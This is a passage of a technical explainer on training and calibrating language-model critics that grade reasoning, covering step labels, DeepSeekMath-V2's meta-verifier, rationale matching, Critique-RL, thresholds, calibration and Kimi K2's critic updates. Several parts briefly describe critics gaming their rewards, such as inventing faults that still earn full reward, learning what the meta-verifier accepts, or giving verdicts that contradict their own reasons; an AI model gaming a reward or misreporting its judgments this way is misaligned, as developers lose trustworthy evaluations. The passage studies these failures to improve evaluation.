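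These labels measure how useful a step is for reaching the correct answer, rather than whether the step is valid. Suppose that after step 1 of the paint solution, seven of eight completions include the sign's second face and reach 6 litres, while one omits it and reaches the correct answer of 3. A common rule labels a step correct if any completion reaches the correct answer, so step 1 is labelled correct despite its false area formula. On hard problems, a sound step can be labelled incorrect because the model can't finish the solution.

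Zhao and colleagues reduced the first error by dividing the success rate after a step by the rate before it and requiring a ratio of at least 0.8. If the success rate was 0.9 before step 1 and 0.125 after it, the ratio is about 0.14, so the step now fails. But step 2, which wrongly leaves out the second face, raises the success rate from 0.125 to nearly 1 and passes easily. The new rule improved their critic's F1 from 73.2 to 75.2. They also compared the labels with those of a language model judge and discarded every solution where the two disagreed on any step, about 51 percent of the total.

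Jia and colleagues avoid the completions and train on final answers alone. Their critic estimates the probability that an error has occurred by each point in the solution. A weighted average combines these estimates into one prediction about the answer, with more weight on points where an error looks likely. This keeps every step involved in training. When they instead used only the highest estimate, which would match the principle that one bad step ruins an argument, the critic learned to judge only at the last step. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck still misleads this critic, because its label implies that every step was sound.

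Formal tools can label steps exactly when the task has fixed rules. Proof assistants are programs that can do this for mathematics, but they only check proofs written in a formal language, and most mathematical reasoning is in prose. Pisano and Navigli instead used planning problems, such as moving stacked blocks or pushing boxes through a warehouse. At each position, their program samples several moves, labels them, and makes the best one. An impossible move scores 0, one that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25, one that will require going back scores 0.5, a legal but inefficient one scores 0.75, and an optimal one scores 1. This produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems without any graphics processors.

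These labels are precise, but they combine validity with usefulness. Moving a block to the wrong place and back loses points, even though the moves are legal and the text describing them makes no false claim. The program also translates each move with a fixed template, so the text doesn't read like a model's normal reasoning. The researchers therefore mixed the planning data with existing mathematics labels.

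It is also possible to train a critic without any labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure how probable a language model finds those signs. Suppose the model gives the three steps of the paint solution probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 of being followed by a plus. The possible positions of the first error then have these scores:

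- step 1: 0.7
- step 2: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- step 3: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012
- no error: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108

The researchers go further by placing many marked solutions in one text, so that the model evaluates each in light of the others, and training a critic to choose the error positions with the highest joint score. At first, the joint score could be very high when every solution had the same label, whatever the actual errors, so they had to add a correction. On the four parts of ProcessBench, the average F1 was 48 after training, compared with 37 when the same model scored each solution separately. The method can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the model calculates a triangle's area as its base times its height, nothing in the training corrects the mistake.

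The next table compares critics trained on each kind of label. All but the last start from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

| Source of labels | Main cost | Typical error | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Skilled labour | Missed errors, and no labels after the first one | 60.6 |
| Experts plus planning problems | As above, plus writing the planning rules | Penalises valid but inefficient steps | 62.9 |
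| Repeated completion | Dozens of model runs per step | Accepts wrong steps that can still lead to the right answer | 28 to 30 |
| Final answers only | One answer check per solution | Treats lucky solutions as sound | 40.2 |
| The model's own probabilities | A few hours of training | Repeats the model's misconceptions | 48.4 (14-billion-parameter general model) |

Repeated completion scores low because its labels are lenient. On the hardest part of the test, the critic that Pisano and Navigli trained this way accepted 96.7 percent of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 4.0 percent of the flawed ones. Adding planning data raised this critic's average F1 from 30.4 to 44.0, but raised that of an already strong critic only from 73.5 to 73.6.

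Another experiment by Jia and colleagues suggests why critics trained on final answers perform worse than those trained on expert labels. They reduced PRM800K's step labels to one label per solution, recording only whether the reasoning contained an error. A critic trained on these labels nearly matched one trained on every step label. If that result holds for other models, the main problem is that a right answer doesn't reliably indicate sound reasoning. Having experts judge each solution as a whole might then provide most of the benefit of labeling every step, at a fraction of the cost.

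How well a critic locates errors doesn't always matter to the user. When Gadetsky and colleagues had ten critics choose the best of eight solutions, all ten averaged between 60.0 and 60.8 percent accuracy, including the one trained without labels. A critic that always chose the best solution would have reached 69.1 percent. This test therefore can't distinguish between the critics, and it is a poor guide for someone who needs to know where an argument fails.

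### How DeepSeekMath-V2's critic learned to score proofs

A developer can start from expert scores for whole proofs and still train a critic to explain its verdicts, as Shao and colleagues did for DeepSeekMath-V2. They collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics website, giving priority to olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that require a proof. A general reasoning model from DeepSeek wrote the proofs, which tended to be short and contain many errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, using the three grades for whole arguments described earlier.

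The researchers trained the critic by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the better ones. For each proof, the critic wrote a list of faults followed by a score. The reward was the product of two numbers. The format reward was 1 if the output contained the required phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise. The score reward was

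1 − |predicted score − annotated score|

If the mathematicians gave a proof 0, a prediction of 0 earned 1, a prediction of 0.5 earned 0.5, and a prediction of 1 earned 0.

This reward favours accurate scores but does little to encourage the critic to express doubt. Suppose a critic assigns a proof a 60 percent chance of deserving 1 and a 40 percent chance of deserving 0. Predicting 1 earns 0.6 on average, while predicting 0.5 earns only 0.5, so the critic does better by choosing 1 than the middle score. The Brier score would favour a prediction of 0.6, but this critic has only three possible scores, and 0.5 means that the proof has minor errors, not that the critic is unsure.

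More seriously, the reward ignores the list of faults. Suppose an expert gives the paint solution 0 because its area formula is wrong. A critic that also gives it 0, but lists the fault as 24 ÷ 8 not being 3, gets the full reward. Training on the score alone can therefore reinforce invented faults. A solver that relied on such a critic would try to fix the correct division and leave the wrong formula in place.

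### Checking the faults with a meta-verifier

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the critic's analysis. Mathematicians first graded a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades in the same way as the critic had learned to predict proof scores. Its instructions contain the following rules:

- If every fault in the analysis is unfounded, the grade is 0.
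- If some faults are real and others are unfounded, it is 0.5.
- If all the faults are real but the analysis describes something inaccurately, or its score doesn't fit the faults, it is also 0.5.
- Otherwise it is 1.

The researchers then continued training the critic with a reward that multiplies all three parts:

reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verification grade

The table applies this formula to a proof that the mathematicians scored 0, assuming that the critic follows the format.

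| Critic's output | Score reward | Meta-verification grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, with a real fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, with only an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 0, with one real and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0.5, with a real fault that fits the score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 0.5, with a real fault too serious for the score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score 1, with no faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |

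Under the old reward, a critic that gave the correct score but invented a fault earned 1; it now earns 0. A critic that gives a nearly correct score and identifies a real fault earns 0.5, or 0.25 if it understates how serious the fault is. The new reward multiplies its parts, since adding them would still give credit for a correct score with a false explanation.

The last row shows a limit of the meta-verifier. It is instructed to judge only the faults that the critic reports, so an analysis that finds none receives full marks even when the proof has obvious errors. The score reward catches this case, but a critic that reports only one of three fatal errors and gives the correct score of 0 still earns the full reward. The training therefore discourages false accusations much more strongly than incomplete reports, and a solver may need several rounds of criticism before the critic has reported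 every error.

On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. A test of the critic's predicted scores alone would have missed this change. But the meta-verifier had also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the gain could come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Expert grades of analyses from before and after training would show whether the analyses really improved.

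### Matching the critic's reasons with human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a group led by Alibaba's Qwen team, tests whether critics find the faults that people find. The researchers used paired replies to users' requests, covering conversation, code, science and several languages. Experts had chosen the better reply in each pair and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons and dropped vague ones, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven reasons.

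A critic in this test lists its reasons, normally five, and then picks a reply. Another language model compares each of the critic's reasons with each human reason and scores the match from 0 to 1. A program then pairs the critic's reasons with the human reasons to get the highest total score, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is that total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all examples. The one-to-one rule prevents a broad remark such as "reply B follows the instructions better" from counting as a match for three specific complaints.

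In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred reply B for four reasons: reply A never names the game, uses hashtags, and exceeds 100 characters, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and matched three of the four reasons, for a score of 0.75. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but because B used emoji, labelled its options clearly, and had a heading stating that the ads were under 100 characters. It hadn't checked their length, and it scored 0 because it matched none of the expert's reasons.

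Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the better reply about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4. The test accounts for part of that shortfall, because a critic that lists five reasons can match at most five of seven, which limits its score to 0.71. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model hiding its goals, and nothing in this experiment shows an intention to deceive.

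They then trained critics with a reward for both the verdict and the reasons. They scored the reasons by average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match human ones come early in the list. If a critic's first two reasons match two of four human ones, it scores (1/1 + 2/2) ÷ 4 = 0.5. If only its fourth and fifth match, it scores (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4, or about 0.16. The critic receives this score if its verdict is right and nothing if it is wrong. The table shows the resulting rationale consistency, in percent.

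| Critic | Same kind of data as in training | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

Rewarding only the critic's verdicts made its reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent, then fell to almost zero when the reward included reasons. These results are more convincing than DeepSeek's 0.96 because they were measured with a different language model from the one used in training. But the improvement was small on creative writing, so the critic may have learned much of what this group of annotators tends to mention.

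Training on reasons also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the larger critic's accuracy rose from 75.7 to 82.0 percent. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work. The critic evidently learned to write good reasons without using them, and it gave verdicts that contradicted its own list.

Human explanations are scarce, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained a model on 12,000 of them to predict the points that a good critique should cover. It could then write such lists for another 48,000 examples that had only verdicts. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the score is

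2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

A critic that matches three of five points scores 0.75 if it omits the other two and 0.6 if it gets them wrong. The scoring therefore penalises false statements more than omissions, but only for points on the list, so a critic can invent a fault about something else without lowering its score.

### Are human reasons the right standard?

For creative writing or helpfulness, people's reasons are close to what the critic is supposed to predict, and there may be no better standard. The gains on JudgeBench suggest that learning these reasons can also help on questions with objectively right or wrong answers.

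Soundness is different because a fault exists whether or not an annotator noticed it. A critic that finds a real gap in a proof that the expert overlooked gets no credit, and under average precision the extra reason lowers the reward by pushing the matching ones down the list. Yeadon and colleagues found that experts also disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Wang and colleagues removed creative-writing examples on which their annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350. That makes the measurements cleaner, but it removes the cases where a single list of human reasons is least adequate.

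Meta-verification also misses faults that a critic leaves out, while matching misses a critic's false complaints. The paint solution has two faults, the missing half and the missing face. A critic that reports only the first gets full marks from DeepSeek's meta-verifier, if its score fits, but matches only half of an expert's list. A critic that reports both and adds a false complaint about the division matches the whole list, but the meta-verifier gives it 0.5. A developer who cares about soundness needs to measure both the share of reported faults that are real and the share of known faults that the critic finds. When a critic reports a fault that isn't on the expert's list, someone should check it before counting it as a mistake.

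### Rewarding critiques that lead to a better answer

Training can also reward a critique for helping a solver, which requires neither human reasons nor a meta-verifier. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a fixed solver attempt a problem, read the critic's comments and try again. They first rewarded the critic only for its effect on the solver's answers, and different versions of this reward failed in opposite ways.

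When the reward depended on whether the second answer was right, or on the change from the first, the critic became too cautious: it protected correct answers but corrected few wrong ones. Another version of the reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic trained on it called for more changes, which corrected more errors but also spoiled more correct answers. In each case the critic got better at recognising one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognising the other.

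The remedy is to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. The second stage keeps that reward, adds another for a correct second answer, and penalises large changes from the first-stage critic. On a standard set of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter critic trained this way judged 82.8 percent of answers correctly, compared with 69.3 percent for the next best method.

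Both rewards depend on final answers, so a critic can lose them even when it is right about the reasoning. Suppose it tells the solver that the paint solution leaves out the factor of one half, but doesn't notice that the solution also leaves out the second face. The solver corrects the area to 12 square metres and changes its answer from 3 litres to 1.5. The critic has reported a real error, but it loses the reward for its verdict because the original answer was right, and it loses the reward for the revision because the new answer is wrong.

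## Calibrating the critic on tasks with checkable answers

A critic's raw scores have no fixed meaning. Of the solutions it scores 8 out of 10, 95 percent might be sound, or 60 percent. A developer can find out by running the critic on solutions whose quality is already known. These usually come from tasks with checkable answers, because they are easy to label.

### Collecting items and measuring the error rates

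The solutions should come from the model that the critic will later judge, and enough of them must be flawed. Only about 7.5 percent of the items in Jain and colleagues' data were invalid, so a developer would need roughly 1,330 such items to get 100 flawed ones. Adding harder problems produces flawed solutions faster, and it doesn't distort the true negative rate (TNR) as long as the flaws resemble those in the solutions the critic will later judge.

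The labels need a source whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that the result of running a program or taking a measurement meets this requirement, but another language model's answer does not, because the two models can go wrong in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), for example, human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality test cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The judge's agreement with the labels is therefore mostly agreement with another model, which the paper lists as a weakness.

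Even a program can check less than it appears to. Substituting 3 into *x*² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution, but an answer that omits −3 would pass the same check. Yin also describes a checker that passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. The developer should take the checker's target from the original problem, never from the solution.

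Next, the developer splits the items into a development set for choosing settings and a test set for measuring the result. All solutions to one problem belong in the same set. Otherwise, the settings can fit the quirks of a problem that also appears in the test set.

Suppose the development set has 400 sound and 200 flawed solutions, and the test set has 200 sound and 100 flawed. The critic scores each solution from 0 to 10, and the developer counts a score of 7 or more as acceptance. On the test set, the critic accepts 184 of the sound solutions and rejects 80 of the flawed ones, so its TPR is 0.92 and its TNR is 0.80.

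Both rates need a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well for proportions, including those close to 0 or 1:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of solutions used to compute it, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval is 0.87 to 0.95 for the TPR and 0.71 to 0.87 for the TNR. If the critic had rejected 16 of only 20 flawed solutions, the TNR would still be 0.80, but its interval would be 0.58 to 0.92. Even a test set of several hundred items therefore gives a very imprecise estimate of the TNR if nearly all of them are sound.

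The formula treats solutions as independent, but ten attempts at one problem often share a mistake. A developer with many attempts per problem should therefore resample whole problems at random, recompute the rates each time, and use the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty.

### Setting a threshold from the costs of the two errors

With a higher threshold, the critic accepts fewer flawed solutions but rejects more sound ones. The table shows the development-set results for three thresholds, with the total harm under two assumptions about how harmful each error is.

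| Accept at or above | TPR | TNR | Sound but rejected | Flawed but accepted | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if accepting a flaw costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 12 | 90 | 102 | 462 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 28 | 38 | 66 | 218 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 120 | 10 | 130 | 170 |

If accepting a flawed solution is as bad as rejecting a sound one, a threshold of 7 is the best of the three. If accepting a flawed solution is five times as bad, 9 is best. But if only a tenth of the solutions in use are flawed, instead of a third, 7 is best even with that five-to-one weighting, because a threshold of 9 would reject so many sound solutions.

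*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) explains why, when a critic guides a solver, accepting a wrong step is often worse than rejecting a correct one. The system may build on a wrong step it has accepted, whereas rejecting a correct step often means only another attempt. Suppose a solver's attempts are independent, 30 percent of them are sound, and it keeps trying until the critic accepts one. With the threshold at 7, about 68 percent of the accepted solutions are sound, and the solver needs 2.4 attempts on average. Raising the threshold to 9 increases the sound share to about 86 percent and the average number of attempts to 4.1.

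Requiring that the critic never accept a flaw can make it reject a lot of sound reasoning, though. Balcan and colleagues construct cases in which allowing one more false acceptance removes an arbitrarily large number of false rejections.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A threshold on the critic's scores only classifies a solution as sound or unsound. Someone deciding whether to pay for an expert review may want the probability that the solution is sound, which requires mapping the scores to probabilities.

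A logistic fit uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters, which the developer estimates from the development set:

probability of soundness = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × score))

With *a* = −4.2 and *b* = 0.7, a score of 6 becomes 0.50 and a score of 9 becomes 0.89. This method works with small samples because it estimates only two numbers, but it fits badly if the true relationship is not logistic.

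An isotonic fit assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It starts from the share of sound solutions at each score and averages neighbouring scores whose shares are out of order. If 70 percent of the solutions scoring 7 are sound but only 60 percent of those scoring 8, and the groups are equally large, both scores get a probability of 0.65. An isotonic fit follows the data more closely than a logistic curve but needs more data, because a group of only five solutions can create a step that is just noise. Neither method can correct a critic's poor ranking of solutions. If sound and flawed solutions receive the same scores, the best possible fit gives every solution the same probability.

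To check the map, the developer makes a reliability table from the test set. This table groups the scores into four bands. The predicted probability for each band is the share of development-set solutions in that band that were sound.

| Score | Predicted probability | Test solutions | Sound | Observed share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.10 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
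| 5–6 | 0.24 | 36 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 7–8 | 0.77 | 56 | 48 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| 9–10 | 0.97 | 148 | 136 | 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.95 |

The map is overconfident in the top band, where it predicts about five flawed solutions among the 148 and there are 12. Chance could explain the gaps in the other bands. The Brier score would combine all the bands into one number, so it wouldn't show that the problem is in the band people are most likely to trust. If the developer refits the map using the test set, the new map needs a fresh test set.

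Calibrated probabilities also make it possible to calculate the threshold directly. If *F* is the harm from accepting a flawed solution and *R* is the harm from rejecting a sound one, accepting has the lower expected harm when the probability of soundness exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *R*). When *F* is five times *R*, the threshold is 0.83, which again means accepting only scores of 9 and 10.

These probabilities depend on the share of sound solutions in the calibration data, which has two sound solutions for every flawed one. In a setting with nine sound solutions for every flawed one, the odds at every score should be 4.5 times higher, so the 0.77 in the third row becomes 0.94. This adjustment is valid only if the distribution of critic scores for sound solutions is the same in both settings, and likewise for flawed solutions.

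### Right answers as labels for sound reasoning

The procedure so far depends on labels that describe the reasoning, but on checkable tasks the label that is easiest to get describes only the answer. If a developer labels every solution with a correct answer "sound", and 10 percent of those solutions contain flawed reasoning, a perfect critic will reject that 10 percent and appear to have a TPR of 0.90.

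More generally, if *f* is the flawed share of right-answer solutions,

apparent TPR = (1 − *f*) × TPR + *f* × (share of those flawed solutions that the critic accepts)

A critic that ignores the reasoning and accepts every right answer scores 1.00 on this measure and beats the perfect critic.

The size of the distortion depends on what counts as a flaw. On the 154 physics solutions with right answers in Yeadon and colleagues' study, a perfect critic would appear to have a TPR of 0.84 if it had to flag the 24 with a false step, and 0.99 if it had to flag only the two without a valid argument.

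An expert audit of a sample can repair the estimate. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 right-answer solutions, accepting 880 and rejecting 120. Experts then judge the reasoning in 100 of the accepted solutions and 60 of the rejected ones, without seeing the critic's verdicts. They find 3 flawed solutions in the accepted sample and 45 in the rejected sample. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives these estimates:

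| | Sound | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | 853.6 | 26.4 | 880 |
| Critic rejects | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 883.6 | 116.4 | 1,000 |

The answer labels implied a TPR of 0.88, but the audit gives 853.6 ÷ 883.6, or 0.97. The audit also gives the share of flawed solutions with right answers that the critic catches, which the answer labels couldn't provide. That share is 90 ÷ 116.4, or 0.77.

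That last figure is much less certain than it looks. Each flaw found in the accepted sample represents almost nine in the full group, and with 3 flaws in 100 solutions, the 95 percent interval for the flaw rate is 1.0 to 8.5 percent. As the flaw rate rises across that range, the critic's catch rate on these solutions falls from 0.91 to 0.55. Most of the remaining uncertainty is among the accepted solutions, so having experts read only the rejected ones would leave it unresolved, even though most of the visible disagreements are there.

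Wrong answers are more reliable labels, but some are misleading because of copying slips or errors in the answer key, so the experts should also review a smaller sample of solutions with wrong answers.

### Correcting the share of solutions that the critic accepts

Many people estimate how often a model reasons soundly by running a critic on a large set of solutions and reporting the share it accepts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat such verdicts as the truth or apply informal fixes, such as combining several prompts. But if a critic's error rates are known, simple algebra gives a better estimate.

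Let *s* be the true share of sound solutions. The critic accepts a proportion TPR of those, and a proportion 1 − TNR of the flawed ones, so

observed acceptance = *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms in *s* gives

observed acceptance = (1 − TNR) + *s* × (TPR + TNR − 1)

and therefore

*s* = (observed acceptance + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

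A lenient critic might have a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, close to the rates of most judges in Jain and colleagues' study. If it accepts 86 percent of a model's solutions, the formula gives the share that are actually sound as (0.86 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.11 ÷ 0.21, or about 52 percent.

Dividing by 0.21 also magnifies errors. If chance moves the observed acceptance rate by one percentage point, the estimate moves by 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8 points. For a critic with a TPR of 0.92 and a TNR of 0.80, the divisor is 0.72, and the same change moves the estimate by about 1.4 points. A critic that accepts sound and flawed solutions equally often has a divisor of zero, and no correction can extract information from its verdicts.

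Errors in the measured TPR and TNR are magnified in the same way. When the samples are separate, the approximate variance of the estimate is

(Var(acceptance) + *s*² × Var(TPR) + (1 − *s*)² × Var(TNR)) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)²

Suppose each critic scores 1,000 new solutions, 52 percent of which are sound, and the developer measured each critic's rates on 200 sound and 100 flawed solutions. The 95 percent interval for the estimated share of sound solutions is roughly 30 to 75 percent for the lenient critic and 45 to 60 percent for the better one. Scoring a million solutions would barely narrow the lenient critic's interval, which would still extend about 20 points either way, because most of the uncertainty comes from measuring its TNR on only 100 flawed solutions. The developer would do better to label more flawed solutions or find another critic.

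The formula can give impossible results. With a TNR of 0.25, the critic accepts three-quarters of flawed solutions, so it should accept at least 75 percent of any large set. If it accepts 70 percent, the formula gives a sound share of −24 percent. A negative share probably means that the critic's error rates on the new solutions differ from those in the calibration, and rounding it up to zero would hide this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes the error rates in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, which finds the values that best explain the data within set limits. An extension lets the rates vary between groups of outputs, which could be, for example, solutions to easy and hard problems.

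Comparisons between models need more care. If the critic has the same TPR and TNR for both models, its acceptance rates understate the true difference but preserve the ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind a correction may not hold equally well for the models being compared. Suppose 70 percent of the solutions from each of two models are sound, and the critic's TPR is 0.92 for both. Its TNR is 0.80 for model A but 0.60 for model B, whose bad arguments are more persuasive. The critic accepts 70.4 percent of A's solutions and 76.4 percent of B's. If the developer corrects both figures using A's error rates, the estimates become 70 percent for A and 78 percent for B, which widens B's false lead from 6 points to 8.

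Measuring the error rates separately for each model fixes this, but it multiplies the labelling work. Panels need a regression-based correction instead, because their members can make the same errors.

### Combining a few expert labels with many critic scores

The correction formula relies on error rates that may come from other data. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by having experts label a random sample of the same solutions that the critic scores. In its simplest form, the estimate is

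(critic's average over all solutions) + (experts' average − critic's average, both over the labelled sample)

The critic gives a precise but possibly biased estimate of the share of sound solutions, and the labelled sample measures the bias. Suppose the lenient critic accepts 86 percent of 10,000 solutions. Experts label a random sample of 200 and find 110 sound, or 55 percent, while the critic accepts 176 of the same 200, or 88 percent. The critic's acceptance rate is 33 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 86 − 33 = 53 percent. This is lower than the experts' 55 percent because the critic's higher acceptance rate on the sample suggests that the sample contained slightly better solutions than the whole set.

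This works without knowing the TPR or TNR. A bad critic doesn't bias the result, but it can make it noisier. With the lenient critic, the difference between expert and critic varies more across solutions than the expert labels alone, so the developer would have done better to ignore the critic.

A tuned version prevents this by giving the critic a weight, *w*:

experts' average + *w* × (critic's average over all solutions − critic's average over the labelled sample)

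A weight of 0 removes the critic from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the simple method. When the critic has scored far more solutions than the experts have labelled, the best weight is the covariance between the critic's and experts' verdicts divided by the variance of the critic's verdicts. For the lenient critic, that weight is about 0.43, so the estimate becomes 55 − 0.43 × 2, or about 54 percent.

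With the best weight, the share of expert labels that the critic saves is the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is

(TPR + TNR − 1)² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*a*(1 − *a*))

where *s* is the true share of sound solutions and *a* is the share that the critic accepts. The table applies the formula to the two critics.

| Critic | Sound solutions | Critic's accuracy | Expert labels saved |
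|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25 | 52% | 62% | 9% |
| TPR 0.92, TNR 0.80 | 52% | 86% | 53% |
| TPR 0.92, TNR 0.80 | 95% | 91% | 24% |

The better critic replaces about half of the labels for a mediocre solver, but only a quarter for a strong one. The strong solver produces fewer flawed solutions, and a larger share of the critic's rejections are mistakes.

### The limit on how many labels a critic can save

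*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a general result about this problem. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can more than halve the number of expert labels needed.

To illustrate the limit, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also correct 900 times. The judge's 100 mistakes do the least harm if it catches all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 100 right ones. Every accepted answer is then right, but a rejected one is equally likely to be right or wrong. Without the judge, the variance of a single label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the rejected fifth of the answers has any variance, and it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.05 across all the answers. The developer therefore needs 0.05 ÷ 0.09, or 56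 percent, as many labels as without the judge. If the model and judge are each correct with probability *p*, the same calculation gives 1 ÷ (2*p*), which approaches one half as *p* approaches 1 but never falls below it.

This calculation assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts at no cost, and that experts label a random sample. It also assumes the most favorable possible pattern of judge mistakes, which real judges won't have. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings were even smaller than the limit.

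The condition concerns accuracy on the particular task, so a critic that is weaker overall can avoid the limit if checking is easier than solving. In the second row of the table, for example, the critic is right 86 percent of the time about a solver that is right 52 percent of the time, and it saves slightly more than half of the labels. The limit applies most clearly when a developer has to evaluate the newest and strongest models with an older critic that makes more mistakes than they do. Expert labels are also hardest to get for those models.

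### Updating the critic during training in Kimi K2

A calibration describes the critic and the solver as they were when the developer collected the data. During reinforcement learning the solver changes, partly in response to the critic, and may begin to make mistakes that the calibration set didn't contain. Balcan and colleagues compare two critics in an idealised setting. The first is trained only on recorded exchanges between a solver and an expert, while the second also gets the expert's corrections on the text that its own verdicts lead to. They prove that, for the same amount of data, the first can accept wrong steps at a far higher rate. This can happen because an early mistaken rejection can lead the solver into a line of reasoning that almost never appears in the recordings and contains an error the critic hasn't learned to recognise.

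*Kimi K2*, a July 2025 technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a critic that keeps learning. K2, a general language model, acts as both solver and critic. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained it on public and in-house preference data to judge responses. Reinforcement learning then combines two kinds of task.

For open-ended requests, such as creative writing, K2 produces several responses. The critic ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics, and the ranking provides the reward. Some rubrics express the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and people write others for particular kinds of instruction.

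On verifiable tasks, such as mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, the developers reward K2 based on checks of its results. They also use its latest attempts at these tasks to update the critic throughout training. According to *Kimi K2*, this grounds the critic's "more subjective judgments in verifiable data" and lets its standards change as K2 changes.

Using fresh attempts addresses the problem that Balcan and colleagues analyse. However, their proof assumes an expert who identifies the first wrong step, and a test of the result provides much less information. K2's critic can learn from a failed test that a program is wrong, but not where the error is. It can also learn to approve bad reasoning that happens to reach a right answer.

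There is little evidence that the updates work. Where the report describes the loop, it claims improvements in areas including creative writing and complex reasoning, but gives no figures and no comparison with a fixed critic. Its benchmark results, such as 65.8 percent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and 49.5 percent on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, measure the model after all of its training, so they can't isolate the effect of updating the critic. They also come from tasks with checkable results. A direct test would train two copies of the model, one with a fixed critic and one with an updated critic, and have experts assess both critics' verdicts on open-ended work.

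It is unclear whether Moonshot kept this step. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) refers to K2's self-critique and extends critics to coding, search and other agent tasks, "on top of verified reward signals". It uses several alternative rubrics to discourage reward hacking. But its account of these critics doesn't mention updating them with attempts at verifiable tasks.

The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), published in July, mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but not how the critic was trained, so it doesn't show whether K3 kept the step. According to 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, an article on the Chinese news site Sina, Moonshot released K3's weights but did not make all of its training data, reward models and training pipeline public. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat K3's training with and without critic updates to measure the difference.

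## Testing the critic where answers cannot be checked

The error rates from a calibration set describe the critic on one kind of task. If a developer calibrates it on competition mathematics and then uses it on medical arguments, the threshold and the probabilities are right only if the critic makes the same mistakes equally often on both. The developer can't find out whether it does by testing it on more mathematics problems.

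### Designing a transfer test

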